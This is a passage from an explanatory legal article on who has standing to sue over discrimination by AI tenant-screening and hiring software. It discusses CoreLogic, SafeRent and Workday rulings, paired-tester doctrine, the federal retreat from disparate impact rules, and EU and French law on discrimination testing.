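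On February 20, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, applied this rule to tenant-screening software in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). The Connecticut Fair Housing Center had sued CoreLogic, whose program CrimSAFE searches for rental applicants' criminal records. The centre said it had diverted resources to investigating the company, helping people it suspected the software had kept out of housing, and teaching the public about such screening. The court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" and dismissed the centre's claim after eight years of litigation. The centre had tried to withdraw the claim months after the oral argument, but the judges refused because withdrawing so late would not save anyone time or money.

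The Second Circuit described the centre's work as advocacy and informational programming, in contrast to HOME's counselling. The difference is slight, because the centre had helped one tenant, Carmen Arroyo, with her son's application and with a complaint to a state agency, which looks a lot like counselling. But the centre's lawyers had argued only that it had diverted resources and that the software frustrated its mission. Another organisation might succeed by showing that biased software had directly disrupted a service it already provided.

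For example, suppose a charity places unemployed people in jobs, and an employer's video-scoring tool begins rejecting its Black clients. The charity has to find them other openings and loses the fees it would have earned for placing them with that employer. It could plausibly claim an injury like HOME's, but a research group that spent the same amount testing the tool could not.

### When the vendor does not make the decision

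Arroyo herself had standing because a landlord had rejected her son Mikhail. In 2016, after he had suffered a serious brain injury, she applied to move him into a larger apartment with her. CrimSAFE found a Pennsylvania shoplifting charge that had not led to a conviction and that the state later withdrew. She argued that screening out people with criminal records disproportionately excluded Hispanic applicants. A paired test could not have supported this claim of disparate impact.

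The trial court had ruled that the Fair Housing Act did not cover CoreLogic because the company neither rents homes nor rejects tenants. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that the Act excludes no type of defendant, so a software company can be liable if it makes housing unavailable. But Arroyo had to show that CoreLogic directly caused the rejection, and she could not. The landlord chose which offences counted and how far back to look, decided which employees could read the full report, and made the final decision. The software's default message told the landlord to check that the records applied and then follow its own policy.

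Arroyo also relied on the "cat's paw" rule, under which a biased person can be responsible for a decision someone else formally makes. The court said the rule applies when the decision-maker exercises no independent judgment. CoreLogic had supplied accurate records the landlord had asked for.

A landlord using CrimSAFE chooses the criteria, but an employer that buys a video-scoring tool may not know why one applicant received 62 and another 71. This difference could affect whether the vendor is liable. An employer that automatically rejects everyone below 65 exercises little judgment about any individual. The vendor has a better defence if a recruiter watches each video and can ignore the score. A test therefore needs to record both the score and what the employer did with it.

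Two earlier rulings by trial courts were more favourable to plaintiffs. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* (2023), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a housing discrimination claim against the company Arroyo had sued, which had since changed its name. That case concerned a score the company calculated with its own formula. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a judge in California let a rejected job applicant sue Workday, a large hiring-software company. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies, unions and the agents of employers. The judge held that Workday could be an agent if employers had handed applicant screening over to its software. Both judges decided only whether the allegations were sufficient, so neither ruling establishes that the software discriminated.

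### Why most image tests have no plaintiff

The experiments with generated and edited faces fall outside these rules because no real person applies for anything, so nobody loses a job or an apartment. When a researcher asks a model what salary to offer the man in a picture, no employer has made a decision. The people in generated pictures do not exist, and although the people in the FOCUS photographs do, the models judged altered versions of their faces, and the results did not affect their careers.

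The 2004 names experiment also had no one who could sue. Real employers ignored Lakisha's applications, but she was fictitious. The researchers had used written applications instead of live testers, who could have gone to court.

| Test | Who receives worse treatment | Who could sue in federal court |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher asks a model to rate generated faces | No real person | Nobody |
| A researcher sends an employer invented applications with generated faces | No real person | Nobody |
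| A volunteer lets a researcher edit a photograph, and a model rates both versions | The volunteer, but only in an experiment | Probably nobody |
| Two testers apply for a job with their own photographs | The tester whom the employer rejects | That tester, in some courts |
| An employer rejects a real applicant, and an expert then tests the software | The applicant | The applicant |

The last row shows how an image test can be useful in court even if the test itself gives nobody standing to sue. Standing determines who may bring a case, not what evidence that person may use. A rejected applicant could ask an expert to send edited photographs through the employer's system and present the results. The results would be persuasive only if the expert used the same model version, instructions and cut-off as the employer. A published gap in another model's answers would prove very little about this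 applicant's rejection.

Government agencies can also sue without a personal injury. The EEOC can sue employers in its own name, and state attorneys general can enforce state law. State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, and some let more plaintiffs sue. Arroyo's quickest success came from a state agency, which held a hearing on her complaint in June 2017. Ten days later, the landlord let Mikhail move in.

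### Real people with their own photographs

Suppose two real testers, one Black and one White, send their own photographs to a landlord who uses software to answer enquiries. The software tells the Black tester that nothing is available and offers the White tester a viewing. This is nearly the situation in *Havens*, with a program in place of the rental agent. The Black tester received false information because of race, the landlord is clearly covered by the Act, and it makes no difference that neither tester wanted to move.

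If the software instead tells both testers the truth about vacancies but ranks the Black tester's application lower, that tester has a harder case. Section 804(d) covers only false statements about availability, so the tester would have to rely on other parts of the Act. The landlord could reply that someone who never intended to rent has lost nothing.

Employment law has no equivalent of section 804(d), and appeals courts have disagreed about job testers. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the court in Chicago held that two Black testers could sue an employer under Title VII although they did not want the job, because the law protects applicants from discrimination in the application process itself. It rejected their claim under an older civil rights law on contracts because they had never intended to make a contract. The Washington court had earlier turned away the testers'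 claims in *BMC Marketing*, partly because Title VII did not yet allow the damages they wanted and partly because they had not shown that the agency was likely to discriminate against them again. Congress added such damages in 1991. A tester who wants a court order against future discrimination still has to show that it is likely to recur, which an employer that has already replaced its model could dispute.

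Both rulings came before *TransUnion*. A tester can now argue that unequal treatment is itself a concrete harm, and an employer can reply that losing an interview the tester never wanted is not. The tester's argument seems stronger in a paired test, because the comparison shows that the employer treated the tester worse than someone else.

Using real people also brings back the problem that Heckman identified, because two testers' faces differ in more than race, which makes the results harder to interpret. Editing one photograph gives a cleaner comparison, but the person in the edited image, unlike a real tester, cannot sue.

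Statistics also complicate the question of who may sue. In the earlier invented test with 500 pairs, only the White-presenting applicant was invited in 50 pairs, and only the Black-presenting applicant in 30. If all the applicants had been real testers, the 50 Black testers and 30 White testers who were rejected while their partners were invited might each have a claim, since Title VII protects every race. No tester in the other 420 pairs would be in Coleman's position, because both partners got the same result.

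The net gap is statistically significant, but it doesn't show which of the 50 Black testers lost out because of race. If the 30 reverse cases were all accidents, and accidents were equally likely in either direction, then about 30 of the 50 would have happened anyway. Race would explain the other 20, so the probability that it explains any particular tester's rejection is only

20/50 = 40%.

A civil plaintiff normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The test as a whole would be good evidence that the system discriminates, but no individual case would meet that standard.

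This point is difficult to overcome when the decision-maker is human, because an employer cannot consider the same applicant again with no memory of the first time. A model can repeat the decision without that memory, so the tester's lawyer could ask the court to order 100 runs with the original photograph and 100 with an edited version in which the tester looks White. If the software issued 40 invitations in the first set and 60 in the second, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 200.

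The lawyer would also need several different edits, in case one of them made the tester look younger or friendlier. The employer must also still have the model, because nobody can repeat the decision if the provider has withdrawn it.

A real person who was rejected provides standing, and the edited photographs help show what caused the rejection. No court has yet ruled on a case that combines the two, so it is uncertain how judges would treat an edited face as evidence.

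### Federal agencies drop disparate impact

The federal retreat from disparate impact extends well beyond employment. In an April 2025 executive order, the president told agencies to stop relying on it as far as possible. The Justice Department removed it from its rules for federally funded programmes in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from its lending rules in April 2026, adopting its proposal largely unchanged (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate impact regulation in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department rescinded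 its own in July without asking for public comment (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

Housing is the most important of these areas for testers. On January 14, 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing all its disparate impact rules (HUD, 2026). It argued that courts, not an agency, should decide when a practice has an unjustified discriminatory effect, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in late April, when Lehman (2026) explained in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that it would abolish the department's three-step test for such claims, the test the Second Circuit applied to CoreLogic.

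A final rule would not abolish the claims themselves, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, and an agency cannot overrule that decision. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance, a coalition of fair-housing organisations (NFHA, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not accept the new reading of the lending law.

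But with less help from federal agencies, plaintiffs have more reason to look for evidence of unequal treatment. The Second Circuit noted in a footnote that a single discriminatory incident might support a claim of disparate treatment, whereas a claim of disparate impact requires a policy and an effect on a group. One tester's experience could therefore be legally enough if the tester can prove what caused it.

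Intent is still hard to prove when the employer only bought the biased tool. But a claim of ignorance becomes less convincing if the employer keeps using the tool unchanged after receiving well-documented results from a tester.

Private organisations carry out much of this work in housing. Federal attempts to cut their funding forced some to close temporarily and most to reduce services, according to NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). These groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The fall is poor evidence that discrimination declined, because organisations with fewer staff can take fewer complaints. In August 2026, a federal judge blocked a plan to end grants to more than 100 of these organisations (NFHA's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026)).

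### Europe does not always need a victim

In the European Union, a discrimination case can sometimes go ahead without an identified victim. The leading judgment is *Feryn* (2008), from the EU's Court of Justice. A director of Feryn, a Belgian garage-door installer, had said publicly that the company would not hire Moroccan fitters because customers did not want them in their homes. Belgium's equality body sued, although no rejected applicant had come forward. The Court held that such a statement was direct discrimination in itself, since it would discourage people from applying. The statement was also enough for a court to presume that the company's hiring was discriminatory, unless the company proved otherwise.

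EU law permits countries to let organisations bring such cases but does not require them to, so the answer depends partly on national law. A test of an AI system also differs from a director's public announcement, and the organisation would first have to persuade a court that its results justified a presumption of discrimination. If it succeeded, the employer would have to explain the gap, which would help outsiders who cannot examine the software. In *Meister* (2012), the same Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired instead, but that a refusal to disclose anything may count against the employer.

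French law explicitly accepts tests. In a 2002 case about nightclub tests run by the campaign group SOS Racisme, France's highest court ruled that criminal judges could not ignore the results merely because the testers had been unfair or deceptive. Under article 225-3-1 of the criminal code, added by a 2006 law, discrimination is an offence even if the person who asked for the job, home or service did so only to prove it. A French tester therefore does not face the American objection that the tester did not really want the apartment.

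However, the article refers to discrimination against "one or more persons" who made a request. A volunteer who applies with a real photograph fits that description, but a generated face probably does not.
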